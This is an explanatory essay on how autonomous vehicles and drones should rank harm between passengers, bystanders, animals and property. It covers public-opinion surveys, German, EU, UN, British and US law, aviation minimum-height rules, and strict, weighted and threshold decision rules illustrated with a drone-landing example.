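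An air taxi failure can set a large risk to one passenger against a small risk to many bystanders. The aircraft might be able to ditch in a river, with a 1 in 100 chance of killing its only passenger, or glide over a town to an airfield, exposing each of 10,000 residents to a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of death. Expected deaths are 0.01 either way. Some people prefer flying over the town because no resident faces much danger. Contract theories can support this choice if each resident would accept so small a risk as part of a fair exchange. Others point out that a million such failures would kill about 10,000 people under either policy. A bystanders-first rule requires ditching in the river, even if the risk to the town were a hundred times smaller. The passenger would then face a 1 in 100 chance of death to spare each resident a 1 in 100,000,000 chance, which is hard to defend.

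### What surveys have found

The best-known evidence comes from *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015), which *Science* published in 2016. It reports six online surveys of US residents recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and paid 25 cents each.

| Participants | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 182 | Whether it is more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians | 76% thought so |
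| 451 | Sacrificing a passenger to save between 1 and 100 pedestrians | 23% approval for one pedestrian, rising with the number saved |
| 259 | How likely they were to buy a car, imagining a relative aboard with them | Median of 19 out of 100 for a car that minimises casualties, 50 for one that protects its passengers |
| 267 | A car that kills its passenger to save ten, with 100 points to share among types of software | Median of 50 points for morality, 50 for other people's cars, 33 for buying one |
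| 376 | Whether the law should enforce such sacrifices | Average agreement below the midpoint in every scenario |
| 393 | How likely they were to consider buying a car, with and without such a law | Median of 21 with the law, 59 without |

"The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles" (2016) found that people approve of cars that would sacrifice their occupants to save more people, and want others to buy them, but would themselves rather ride in a car that protects its occupants. The paper warns that a law requiring such sacrifice could slow adoption so much that it led to more deaths than it prevented.

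Several of the surveys found a large gap between approving of a car and being willing to buy it. The size of that gap in a real market is less certain, because participants were imagining buying a product they had never used. In the survey with a relative aboard, even the passenger-protecting car reached only the midpoint of the scale. The scenarios also made every outcome certain, as the trolley problem does. Most people rejected killing a passenger to save one pedestrian but accepted it to save ten, so the approval figures are closer to minimising casualties and don't support putting bystanders first.

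Majority opinion changes with the stakes. Streetsblog NYC's *New Yorkers Want Driverless Cars to Prioritize Pedestrian Safety* (2017) reported a poll of 880 likely voters for Transportation Alternatives, a group that campaigns for street safety. Four in five thought a car should swerve to avoid a pedestrian even if its occupant might be injured. Car owners were over-represented, at 68% of respondents against 46% of the city's households, so self-interest among non-drivers does not fully explain the result. But the question compared a possible injury to the occupant with a certain collision with the pedestrian, and a rule that counted harm to each equally would usually favour swerving too.

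People appear more willing to sacrifice themselves in laboratory studies. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017) had people drive a virtual car towards obstacles in two lanes, with self-sacrifice as one of the conditions. Participants mostly spared the greater number. BioEdge describes a study at Osnabrück University in which 189 participants were generally willing to give up their own lives for a group of pedestrians. No one could get hurt in these experiments, which made it easier to choose self-sacrifice. Radun and colleagues (2019) surveyed drivers about a more ordinary choice between a head-on crash with a lighter car and leaving the road at the risk of rolling over. The drivers were reluctant to endanger themselves.

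#### The Moral Machine and its critics

In *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues used an online game to collect 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Users saw a car in an unavoidable accident and chose who should die. In one scene the brakes fail, and the car can either kill three elderly people crossing against a signal or swerve and kill its three passengers, one of them a boy. The software randomly varied the victims' ages, number, sex and social status, whether they were inside the car, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. This let the team estimate how much each feature changed a person's chance of being spared.

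Players most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. Being young rather than old raised a character's chance of being spared by 49 percentage points. The preference for pedestrians over passengers was weak, and about equally so in all three groups of countries that the researchers identified. Players also favoured pedestrians who crossed legally over those who didn't, but less so in countries that were poorer or had weaker rule of law. The players chose to take part, so they don't represent their countries, and the game told them exactly who would die.

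A more basic criticism is that users had to choose one group or the other. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, surveyed 1,174 people in the United States and 1,178 in Britain, in samples designed to resemble the two populations. Some had to choose which group the car should kill, while others could also choose to treat both groups equally. Of those forced to choose, 87.7% would save women over men, but 97.9% of those offered equal treatment preferred it. Equal treatment was also the most common answer for pedestrians against passengers. In a follow-up with 843 Americans and different wording, opinion on reckless bystanders was almost evenly divided, with 53.1% wanting the car to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it.

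Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that the two unequal options contained the word "kill" and the equal one did not. With the more neutral wording of the follow-up, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions. They also had unpublished data from 585,531 players who set a slider for each preference after finishing the game. For pedestrians against passengers, the most common setting was the midpoint. The critics and the original team therefore agree about pedestrians and passengers, though they disagree about age. Many people seem to think that being inside or outside the car should not matter in itself.

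Other critics doubt that the exercise is useful. Furey and Hill (2020), in *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars*, argue that the project makes people less likely to accept the cars. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, which reviews earlier surveys, reports that people prefer a car to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop, whether or not this leads to the best outcome. None of the three rankings predicts that preference. It may reflect a wish for predictable cars, or discomfort with a machine choosing whom to harm.

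#### Sharing out risk

Krügel and Uhl tested small risks of death rather than certain death. Their December 2021 study used a sample of 1,807 people in Germany, representative by age, gender and state. Participants saw a driverless car travelling between two other road users and moved it left or right in 99 small steps. Moving closer to one road user made a collision with that road user more likely, and the overall chance of a crash was lowest in the middle. Any crash would kill everyone involved.

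On average, people moved the car away from the vehicle with more passengers, even though this raised the overall chance of a crash. They did much the same when told to imagine themselves inside. The shifts were small. People moved the car about two steps for each unit of imbalance between the two sides when it was empty and 1.6 when they imagined themselves aboard, and the difference was not statistically significant. In a follow-up with about 100 of the participants, nearly all understood that the middle was safest for the passenger. Krügel and Uhl conclude that people are more altruistic about risks than about certain death. They compare this to entering a burning building to save a child, which people are more willing to do if they have a chance of surviving.

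This result weakens the social dilemma but doesn't remove it. Participants accepted a slightly higher risk to move danger from a fuller car to an emptier one, but they never chose directly between themselves and somebody outside, and they lost nothing if the imaginary car crashed. Krügel and Uhl suggest repeating the study with real money at stake. Their 2025 paper, *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, extended the work to nearly 11,000 people in eight countries and found very similar preferences. The earlier German participants gave a cyclist slightly more room than a car with one passenger, but the international study found no significant difference for cyclists.

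Newer work also suggests that the effect of a ranking on demand varies from place to place. Nazari and Noruzoliaee (2025), in *Planning and Policy for Safer Roads with Autonomous Vehicles*, surveyed 176 people in San Francisco and 159 in San Antonio about their willingness to ride under different rules, and used the answers in a statistical model to simulate each policy. San Franciscans began with more confidence in the cars, but their confidence and willingness to ride fell significantly under rules that put pedestrians first. In San Antonio, attitudes were fairly stable and improved modestly, particularly when the rule favoured passengers. The samples are small and came from online market-research panels, so the difference between the cities may not replicate. Still, the results show that the worry about demand persists in a city where robotaxis are familiar.

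Some people object to the machine deciding at all. *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* (Dong, You and Li, 2025) reports two experiments, one on whether to sacrifice a pedestrian (254 people) and one on whether to sacrifice the driver (269 people). In both, participants preferred to leave the decision to a human driver. That isn't possible in a car without a human driver, so the nearest substitute is for people to settle the ranking in advance.

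### What opinion can settle

Surveys are relevant evidence of whether people will ride in vehicles that follow a given rule, but records of actual rides would be better. For example, a city could publish how its robotaxis rank harms and see whether bookings fall.

Public opinion may also matter to the moral question itself if contract theories are right. Krügel and Uhl suggest training driving software on the judgments of a representative sample, which would stand in for the agreement of the people at risk. They think these judgments deserve respect partly because people make them calmly, before they know which side of a crash they will be on. But a majority can approve a rule without the consent of everyone it affects, such as cyclists outvoted by motorists. An online survey that took a median of four and a half minutes is also a weak basis for deciding how cars should distribute harm.

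Surveys can't establish which ranking is right, because people may share a prejudice. In the Moral Machine, for example, players' choices favoured people of high social status, but on the sliders the same players mostly asked for equal treatment. The data don't resolve this conflict, and preferring the slider answers takes a moral argument about why status should not affect who lives. Awad and colleagues advise policymakers not to treat their results as the final word. *Goodness behind a wheel* describes a more modest use of surveys, in which researchers combine the public's intuitions with expert judgment.

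### How a ranking changes behaviour

Surveys also treat the behavior of the people in each scene as fixed, although people could act differently if they knew how the vehicle ranked harms. Economists call it moral hazard when someone takes more risk because another party will bear the consequences. Morris, Maddalon and Miner apply this idea to autonomous machines in *On the Moral Hazard of Autonomy*, a NASA Langley Research Center paper that they describe as speculative.

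In one form, people shift risk onto the machine. A pedestrian in New York watches for distracted drivers, but if she knows that every car will stop for her, she may step out without looking, or even jump in front of cars to test them. A driver in Chandler, Arizona, admitted illegally driving around a hesitant Waymo robotaxi. The paper gives a similar explanation for the death of a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018. The safety operator of the Uber test car that hit the pedestrian had spent 36% of the drive watching television on her phone, and the paper suggests that the car's good performance had led her to hand her responsibility to it.

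If pedestrians take risks because they expect cars to stop, a rule that puts bystanders first might put more of them in danger, especially when a car's brakes fail. Proposed remedies include making cars less cautious or having them occasionally do something unexpected but safe. Less cautious cars would also endanger careful pedestrians, which seems hard to justify for the sake of deterring a few reckless ones. The evidence that pedestrians take such risks is a handful of anecdotes, and most people have a strong reason not to test whether a moving car will stop. Occupants may also become less careful, since a passenger who believes the car will always protect her has less reason to fasten her seat belt.

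In the other form, one party shifts risk onto another. In the paper's example, a high-school student, Billy, buys an autonomous drone to film his marching band in a parade. The seller practically guarantees that it is safe and doesn't mention that it often loses navigation and communication. It loses both over the parade and lands on the head of Melissa, a flute player, who goes to hospital with cuts. In the paper's analysis, the seller is to blame for hiding the fault and Billy for not asking about it. The analysis treats this as the seller shifting risk to the buyer, but the person hurt is Melissa, who had no part in the sale.

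An occupants-first car would work much the same way even if the seller were honest. The customer would pay for protection, and some of the risk would shift to pedestrians who had no part in the purchase. The authors think that policy and liability can often deal with risk that one party shifts onto another. For liability to work here, an injured pedestrian would need a claim against the company that chose the ranking, because the passenger may not know what it is.

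## What the law says about whose safety comes first

Liability law determines who pays after someone is hurt. A few laws also restrict how a company's software may rank harms. The debate over such restrictions has gone on longest in Germany, where it began with a hijacked aircraft.

### Germany

In January 2003 a man in a stolen motor glider circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. He landed without hurting anyone. In response to that flight and the attacks of 11 September 2001, the German parliament passed an Aviation Security Act that allowed the air force to shoot down an aircraft if someone meant to kill people with it and nothing else would stop them.

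The Federal Constitutional Court struck down this power on 15 February 2006. One ground was jurisdiction, since the constitution did not let the federal parliament give the armed forces this task. The other ground was human dignity and the right to life. By shooting down a hijacked airliner, the state would be using innocent passengers and crew as a means of saving people on the ground. The court rejected several arguments for doing so:

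- *The passengers will die within minutes anyway.* The court answered that a human life has the same protection however short it is likely to be. It also doubted that anyone on the ground could be sure of the facts in time.
- *By boarding, they accepted the risk.* The court called this presumed consent an unrealistic fiction.
- *They have become part of the weapon.* In the court's view, this argument openly treats people as things.

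The judges saw no breach of dignity in shooting down an aircraft that carries nobody, or only the attackers, who are responsible for their own situation. A delivery drone carries nobody, so the ruling is no reason to avoid destroying it.

The ruling applies less clearly to a robotaxi whose brakes have failed. It concerned the state deliberately killing particular people who were already trapped, whereas a manufacturer sets its rule years ahead, for people it cannot identify, and usually chooses between probabilities of death. A rule that minimises deaths might lower everyone's risk before any accident happens, a benefit the passengers on the hijacked plane never had. But a statute requiring cars to kill one passenger to save ten pedestrians would look much more like the law the court struck down. The Road Traffic Act did not yet cover the question in 2016, so Daimler was relying on this kind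 of constitutional reasoning when it stated that year that German law forbids choosing one person over another.

#### The Ethics Commission's rules

Germany's transport ministry appointed an Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving in 2016, chaired by Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Constitutional Court. Its June 2017 report contains 20 rules, three of which concern unavoidable harm.

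Rule 7 requires the system to accept damage to animals or property in an unavoidable accident if that prevents injury to a person. Rule 8 states that nobody can write a standard for true dilemmas, such as a choice between one life and another, because they depend too much on the situation. Rule 9 prohibits distinguishing between people by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental condition. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another and bars people who help create the risks of traffic from sacrificing people who are not involved.

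Under Rule 9, general programming to reduce the number of injuries may also be justifiable. This is hard to reconcile with the ban on offsetting, since such software will sometimes injure one person instead of three. The commission's reasoning, much like that given above for the robotaxi, was that programming is in each person's interest if it lowers everyone's risk equally before anyone knows who the victims will be. The members admitted that they had not agreed on every part of this.

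They also refused to impose a duty on anyone to sacrifice himself for others. Occupants therefore have some protection too, and the ban on sacrificing the uninvolved does not always rank bystanders first.

#### What became law

The commission could only advise, but in July 2021 parliament added section 1e to the Road Traffic Act, which sets technical conditions for vehicles that drive themselves in approved areas. Such a vehicle needs an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If the system cannot avoid harming one of several legally protected interests, it must take account of how important each is, with human life as the highest priority. If it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it may not weight those lives by personal characteristics.

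| The commission's rule | In section 1e? |
|---|---|
| Human life ranks above property and animals | Yes, though the section names only human life |
| Preventing any personal injury ranks above property and animals | Only in part, through the general duty to consider how important each interest is |
| No distinction by personal features | Yes, where lives are at risk |
| No offsetting of victims | No |
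| Programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable | Only as a general aim of reducing harm |
| No sacrifice of uninvolved people | No |

Parliament therefore enacted the least controversial rules. Almost nobody wants a car to put property before a human life, or to choose whom to hit by age. Parliament omitted the rule about uninvolved people, which is the only one that bears directly on a choice between the robotaxi's passenger and the woman on the crossing.

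### The European Union

European law does address that choice, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). The regulation governs type-approval, the official check that a vehicle design must pass before anyone can sell it. It covers fully automated vehicles that run in a predefined area or on a fixed route, and cars that park themselves. Its performance requirements contain four provisions on ranking harm.

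1. In ordinary driving, the automated driving system must adapt to safety risks and "give the highest priority to the protection of human life".
2. In "an unavoidable alternative risk to human life", meaning that the system can only choose which life to endanger, it "shall not provide for any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics of humans".
3. Protecting people outside the vehicle "shall not be subordinated" to protecting the people it carries.
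4. The strategy for avoiding or mitigating a collision "should" take the vulnerability of the road users involved into account. The other three provisions use "shall".

The third provision rules out the position that Car and Driver attributed to Mercedes-Benz in 2016. A manufacturer may not program a robotaxi to save its passenger simply because she is the passenger. But the provision does not forbid always putting people outside the vehicle first, or counting everyone the same.

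Suppose a robotaxi that counts everyone equally must either hit a pedestrian on a crossing or swerve into a bridge parapet. It stays on course if swerving would be more likely to kill its passenger than staying on course would be to kill the pedestrian. That seems lawful, because the car would have swerved if the probabilities had been reversed, so the pedestrian's being outside the vehicle did not affect the decision.

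Because older people are more likely to die in a crash, software that estimated expected harm as accurately as possible would tend to steer towards the younger person. The ban on personal characteristics appears to forbid this, even though the software would be measuring fragility rather than the worth of a life. Yet under the fourth provision, the software should consider vulnerability. The natural way to reconcile the two is to define vulnerability by type of road user, so that a cyclist counts as more vulnerable than a lorry driver, but age and sex are ignored. The regulation does not state this, and although it lists wheelchair users among road users, using a wheelchair could also count as a personal characteristic.

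None of the four provisions refers to the number of people at risk. The size of a group is not a personal characteristic of its members, so the text seems to let a manufacturer program a vehicle to spare the larger group.

A provision on shuttles shows how the safety of occupants and bystanders can conflict in everyday service. Where no specific traffic rule applies, a vehicle intended to carry standing or unbelted passengers should not accelerate or brake at more than 2.4 metres per second squared, because they might fall. Ignoring reaction time, a shuttle travelling at 30 km/h needs about 14.5 metres to stop at that rate, compared with about 4.3 metres in an emergency stop at 8 metres per second squared. If a child runs out ten metres ahead, the shuttle can stop in time only by braking harder than the limit, which could make passengers fall. Under the regulation, exceeding the limit may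 be appropriate depending on the risk to each side, but the manufacturer decides how much risk to the child justifies the risk to passengers.

#### The amendment of March 2026

The European Commission amended the regulation on 3 March 2026, changing its scope, some definitions and part of the compliance assessment. The performance requirements, including all four provisions on ranking, are unchanged from 2022.

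A new annex sets stricter terms for automated valet parking, requiring the system to avoid every collision with a road user or obstacle that cuts into, crosses or stands in its path. That is a reasonable demand of a car limited to 30 km/h in a car park, and a car that meets it hardly needs to rank harms. The amendment is also a step towards large-scale sales of these systems. Until now the EU has admitted driverless vehicles under a small-series scheme that caps registrations at 1,500 per type each year, so the provisions on ranking have applied to few cars.

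#### How an authority would check

The manufacturer has to document its analysis, including how the system decides on emergency manoeuvres. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025) says the authority then makes spot checks to see that the argument is understandable and logical and that the system implements it. The authority must also test how the system reacts to simulated faults in individual units. The Commission's research centre published this guidance to help manufacturers and authorities, but it adds nothing on the paragraph with the rules on unavoidable risk to life, so two authorities could reasonably reach different views on the same car.

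The general safety threshold does not fill the gap, because it measures only overall risk. It defines an "unreasonable risk" as an overall level of risk "for the vehicle occupants and other road users" that is higher than with a comparable human-driven vehicle. For example, if human drivers would kill ten occupants and ten other people over a given distance, and a driverless fleet would kill three occupants and fifteen others, the total falls from 20 to 18. A manufacturer could argue that the fleet passes, even though it kills more people outside its vehicles. The duty not to subordinate people outside the vehicle would be relevant here, but it governs the software's priorities and sets no limit on how the casualties divide. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) describe two ways to make such rules more concrete, either of which would help in this example: giving manufacturers metrics and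 checklists, or defining "safety" and "risk" more precisely.

### The United Nations rules

The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted its rules for driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules are in two texts because two treaties govern the subject. UN Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise each other's approvals. It will enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless enough parties object. Global Technical Regulation 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that also includes countries, such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

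*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, quotes the central clauses of the January 2026 draft. The system's driving behaviour "shall not cause a collision", and when a collision cannot be avoided, the system "shall aim to mitigate its severity". The severity clause names no party, so it puts neither occupants nor bystanders first. It also lacks the EU's bans on weighting people by personal characteristics and on subordinating people outside the vehicle. GlobalAutoRegs lists the experts' last changes before the vote, which covered numbering, punctuation, the examples in tables, fallback requirements and data recording but did not rank the parties.

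Reducing severity is easy to apply when only one collision is possible, because braking harder usually helps everyone. It becomes ambiguous when the car can choose between collisions, because severity can be measured in several ways. If a two-tonne car can hit either a wall at 50 km/h or a 70 kg pedestrian at 30 km/h, which collision counts as less severe depends on the measure used.

- *By the energy of the crash,* hitting the wall is nearly three times as severe.
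- *By the sudden change in the car's own speed,* the gap is far larger. The wall takes off all 50 km/h, whereas hitting the pedestrian slows the car by about 1 km/h.
- *By expected injury,* hitting the pedestrian is probably worse, since belts and airbags protect the occupants and nothing protects her.

The first two measures are convenient for engineers and favour the occupants, though nobody decided that they should. The sudden change in speed, known as delta-V, is already part of the UN discussions. A European proposal from October 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises, would set delta-V thresholds for all the vehicle categories covered, as part of changes to how manufacturers monitor and report incidents. This is a sensible use of delta-V for collisions between vehicles, but using it to guide steering would be dangerous for pedestrians.

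UN Regulation 157, an older regulation on automated lane keeping, has a clearer principle. It requires a system to avoid a collision if it can do so safely "without causing another one" (text as reproduced by Lexploria). A car therefore may not avoid one crash by steering into someone who was safe. This is close to the German commission's rule on uninvolved people and fits the survey finding that people prefer a car to stay in its lane and brake. It offers no guidance for cases where the car will hit someone whatever it does.

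Governments may still keep stricter rules than the global one, as Sidley points out, so the EU's provisions can remain in force. The 1958 agreement complicates this for Regulation 185. If the EU accepted foreign approvals under that regulation in place of its own, the protection of people outside the car would depend on the UN text.

The working group also expects at least two rounds of amendments to the rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs. At its October session in Sydney, Britain pointed out that some requirements have no matching provision for assessment. Japan raised the problem of end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to decisions. Such systems complicate any legal ranking. The EU forbids a system to "provide for" weighting by personal characteristics, which makes sense if an engineer writes the weights. But a trained model might brake later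 for some kinds of people without anyone having designed it to, and an inspector would find nothing wrong in the design documents.

#### Whether animals are road users

Sentient Futures' proposal would have changed the definition of "other road user" to include animals. The experts who reviewed it in May 2026 noted that the draft already treats animals as relevant to driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs, one of the draft's annexes lists animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists. A system therefore has to deal with a deer on the road whether or not the definition includes animals. The open question was whether the rules should also protect the deer.

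The experts postponed the matter to a July meeting in Brussels, after the vote, so the proposal can now succeed only as a later amendment. None of the papers GlobalAutoRegs lists for the October session concerns animals, which suggests that the idea has not advanced, though the group may not have dropped it.

Counting animals as road users would have meant that duties such as keeping a safe distance applied to them too, but it would not have given them equal priority with people when a car has to hit one or the other. Germany's rules, for example, would still rank a person above a deer. The objection about insects is a fair criticism of the wording, but a size threshold would answer it. The valet-parking rules already use one for people, requiring the manufacturer to specify the smallest vulnerable road user its system can detect.

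### Britain and the United States

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does not rank harms. It requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles, which must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that roads in Great Britain are safer overall than they would be without those vehicles. Any ranking would have to come from the statement or from secondary legislation. Both were still at an early stage in 2025, when the UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles* invited evidence on the first and its *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* invited evidence on the second.

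The standard of the careful and competent driver gives little guidance once the brakes have failed. Such a driver would have avoided most emergencies, but careful people react differently to the rest, usually on instinct. The Act aims at road safety in general, which is compatible with occupants gaining a great deal while pedestrians lose a little. People consulted before the Act recognised this. The joint report by the Scottish Law Commission and its counterpart for England and Wales includes a section on equity in the distribution of risk where it covers their comments on possible safety standards.

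The UN regulation is not yet in force. For now, Britain's pilot scheme takes its requirements for the driving system from the March 2026 draft, according to *Interacting with self-driving vehicles*, a government guide for the emergency services.

British law gives injured occupants and bystanders the same right to compensation. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the people injured and can then seek the money from whoever was at fault. An injured pedestrian would not have to find out how the car ranked her safety, but the insurer would have a reason to do so, since it could help establish fault.

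The United States had no federal regulation of automated driving systems as of March 2026, according to Sidley. Federal standards must be specific and objective, and manufacturers certify that their own vehicles comply. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in February 2026, would replace the mixture of state rules with a clearer federal framework. Sidley thinks the country will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its own law. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, asked the public about the UN draft's technical merit, its fit with American standards, its effect on innovation, and any relevant data, but not about how a vehicle should divide risk between the people inside and outside it.

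In its September 2016 policy, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) listed ethical considerations among 15 topics for manufacturers to address, and urged them to resolve conflicts between one person's safety and another's consciously and openly. A year later it replaced the policy with one that had 12 topics and left out ethics. NHTSA is now revising its voluntary guidance again, with comments open until 31 July 2027. The possible chapters listed by GlobalAutoRegs include safety cases, crashworthiness and behaviour after a crash, but none on ranking harms. An American manufacturer therefore chooses its own ranking, and may have to defend it to a jury in a state court if someone dies.

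### Flying high enough to land

Aviation law's main rule keeps aircraft where a failure would leave a tolerable choice, and the law rarely covers the choice between victims. Except during take-off and landing, pilots in the United States must fly high enough to make an emergency landing "without undue hazard to persons or property on the surface" if an engine fails. The international version, which Europe also uses, has nearly the same wording and applies over towns and open-air crowds.

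American rules also set fixed minimum heights. Over a congested area, an aircraft must stay at least 1,000 feet above the highest obstacle within 2,000 feet horizontally, but the general rule can require more. A small aeroplane that glides nine metres for every metre it descends can cover about 2.7 km from 1,000 feet in still air. If its engine stops over the middle of a town 10 km across, it needs about 1,800 feet to glide the 5 km to open country. Unless there is a park or river closer, the general rule requires that greater height.

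The word "undue" means that some hazard is allowed, and the rule mentions people and property together without ranking them. It also omits the people on board. This may be because the pilot shares their fate and so needs no law to make him care about their safety. An aircraft without a pilot aboard lacks that safeguard, so its designers have to account for passengers' safety themselves.

Height also helps some aircraft less than others. A four-rotor drone does not glide, so if it loses a rotor and can't stay up, extra altitude mostly gives a parachute time to open and lets the wind carry the drone farther. Regulators authorise drone flights under separate rules that depend more directly on who is underneath.

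If an aircraft's engine stops in flight, the pilot may break any US flight rule as far as the emergency requires. The law then doesn't fix whose safety the pilot must put first. It relies on the pilot's judgement, but an autonomous aircraft has only the judgement programmed into it.

### The texts side by side

| Text | What it ranks | What it forbids | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| German court ruling, 2006 | No order among innocent people | The state killing innocent passengers to save others | How far this applies to software and to small risks |
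| German Ethics Commission, 2017 (advice only) | People above animals and property | Distinctions by personal features, offsetting victims, sacrificing the uninvolved | True dilemmas |
| German Road Traffic Act, section 1e | Human life highest | Weighting lives by personal characteristics | Occupants against bystanders, numbers |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426, as amended in 2026 | Human life highest | The same weighting, and putting people outside below people inside | Numbers, how to use vulnerability, whether people outside may come first |
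| UN rules of 2026 (clauses as drafted in January) | No order of parties | Causing a collision | What severity means, and for whom |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | No order of parties | Nothing specific to unavoidable harm | Nearly everything, until the safety principles exist |
| US federal road law | No order of parties | Nothing specific to automated driving systems | The whole ranking, subject to state law and the courts |
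| Minimum-height rule for aircraft | No order between people and property below | Flying too low to land without undue hazard to them | What to do after the failure |

These texts leave much undecided in the case of the minibus from the previous section, which must either go through a parapet, killing its eight passengers, or hit one pedestrian. The EU regulation lets the manufacturer choose to hit the pedestrian because eight is more than one, but not because the eight are its customers. Section 1e leads to much the same answer through its aim of reducing harm. The German commission's rules conflict here, because they forbid sacrificing an uninvolved pedestrian but don't oblige the passengers to give up their lives for her. In most of the United States, the manufacturer could choose either course, and a court would judge that choice only afterward, at trial.

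## Strict rankings and weighted trade-offs

A manufacturer that has decided whose safety comes first still has to turn that decision into a rule that software can apply. The form of the rule matters as much as the order of priority. Two companies could both rank people above property and still land the same drone in different places, because one treats the ranking as absolute and the other gives each harm a numerical weight.

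### Three forms of rule

Suppose the software has estimated the expected harm of each option *a* at every level of the ranking. The harm at the top level, such as deaths, is *h*₁(*a*), the harm at the next level is *h*₂(*a*), and so on down to *h*ₙ(*a*), which might be the loss of the vehicle.

A strict ranking compares two options level by level, from the top down. Option *a* is better than option *b* if *h*ᵢ(*a*) < *h*ᵢ(*b*) at the first level *i* where they differ. This ordering is called "lexicographic" because dictionaries order words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match. ETHAN, a software agent for unmanned aircraft, orders its plans strictly.

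A weighted trade-off gives each level a weight *w* and selects the option with the smallest total:

*W*(*a*) = *w*₁*h*₁(*a*) + *w*₂*h*₂(*a*) + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ(*a*)

Some software for choosing landing sites adds up risk scores like this.

A strict ranking with a threshold sets a limit, γ, below which all risks to people count as equal. It replaces *h*₁ with the excess over that limit,

*e*₁(*a*) = max(*h*₁(*a*) − γ, 0),

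and then applies the strict ranking. Every option at or below γ scores zero at the top level, so the next level decides between them.

For any particular list of options, a large enough weight on human life makes a weighted trade-off agree with a strict ranking, but no single weight works for every list. If a life has a weight of *w* dollars, saving a 20,000-dollar drone outweighs any increase of less than 20,000/*w* in the chance of a death, however large *w* is.

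### The lake, the car park and the playground

All the figures in this example except the value of a life are invented. A drone worth $20,000 has lost a motor and can reach a lake or an empty car park. The example later adds a grass verge beside a playground as a possible landing site.

| Landing site | Chance of a death | Drone | Weighted total at $13 million per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake | 1.0 in 10 million | Lost | $20,001.30 |
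| Empty car park | 1.1 in 10 million | Saved | $1.43 |
| Verge beside a playground | 1 in 1,000 | Saved | $13,000.00 |

A strict ranking sends the drone into the lake because the estimated risk of killing someone is 1.0 in 10 million there, compared with 1.1 in 10 million otherwise. That reduces the risk by 1 in 100 million. If the same emergency happened repeatedly, the rule would destroy an average of 100 million drones, worth $2 trillion in total, for each life it saved. The difference in risk probably isn't real, since no software can estimate such a small risk to within 10%.

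A strict ranking with people at the top uses its lower levels only to break ties, and two options almost never have exactly the same estimated risk to people. The software would therefore hardly ever use the manufacturer's ranking of animals, buildings and the vehicle, however carefully it was made.

A weighted trade-off avoids this but requires a price for a death. Government agencies already use one, the value of a statistical life, to decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. It is based on what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently gives that figure, which the department adjusts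 for prices and incomes. The figure for 2023 was $13.2 million.

At $13 million per life, the extra risk at the car park costs 13 cents, so the weighted rule favors saving the drone, and most people would agree.

Suppose people have filled the car park, and the only alternative to the lake is the verge beside the playground. The verge costs $13,000 and the lake just over $20,000, so under the weighted rule the drone lands beside the children, where the risk of a death is 10,000 times higher than at the lake. Using the newer figure of $14.2 million doesn't change the result.

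One response is that the weight given to a life is too low. Any value above about $20 million per life would send this drone into the lake. But sending a $40,000 drone into the lake would require a value above $40 million per life, so the price of the vehicle would still determine how much danger the children face.

I think most people would say, on reflection, that the weighted rule misuses the value of a statistical life. That figure is a guide to how much to spend on protecting people. It was never meant as the price at which a company may endanger someone else's child to save its own equipment. The children bear the risk so that the owner can save $20,000. A defender of the weighted rule can reply that lorries also put children at risk for profit when they drive past playgrounds, but no authority would allow a lorry to pass if it had a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a child on that trip.

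The result also depends on conventions unrelated to drones. According to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission issued guidance in April 2024 that valued children's lives at twice the adult rate, then withdrew it in February 2026, returning to a single value for all ages. With the doubled value, the verge would cost $26,000 and the drone would go into the lake. A driverless car in the EU could not use the doubled value, because EU law forbids weighting lives by personal characteristics, which presumably include age.

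### What a threshold changes

If the threshold is a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a death, the lake and the car park are both below it, so they tie at the top level and the software saves the drone. The verge is far above the threshold, so the software chooses the lake over the verge. The threshold leads to a sensible choice in both cases without anyone having to put a monetary value on a life.

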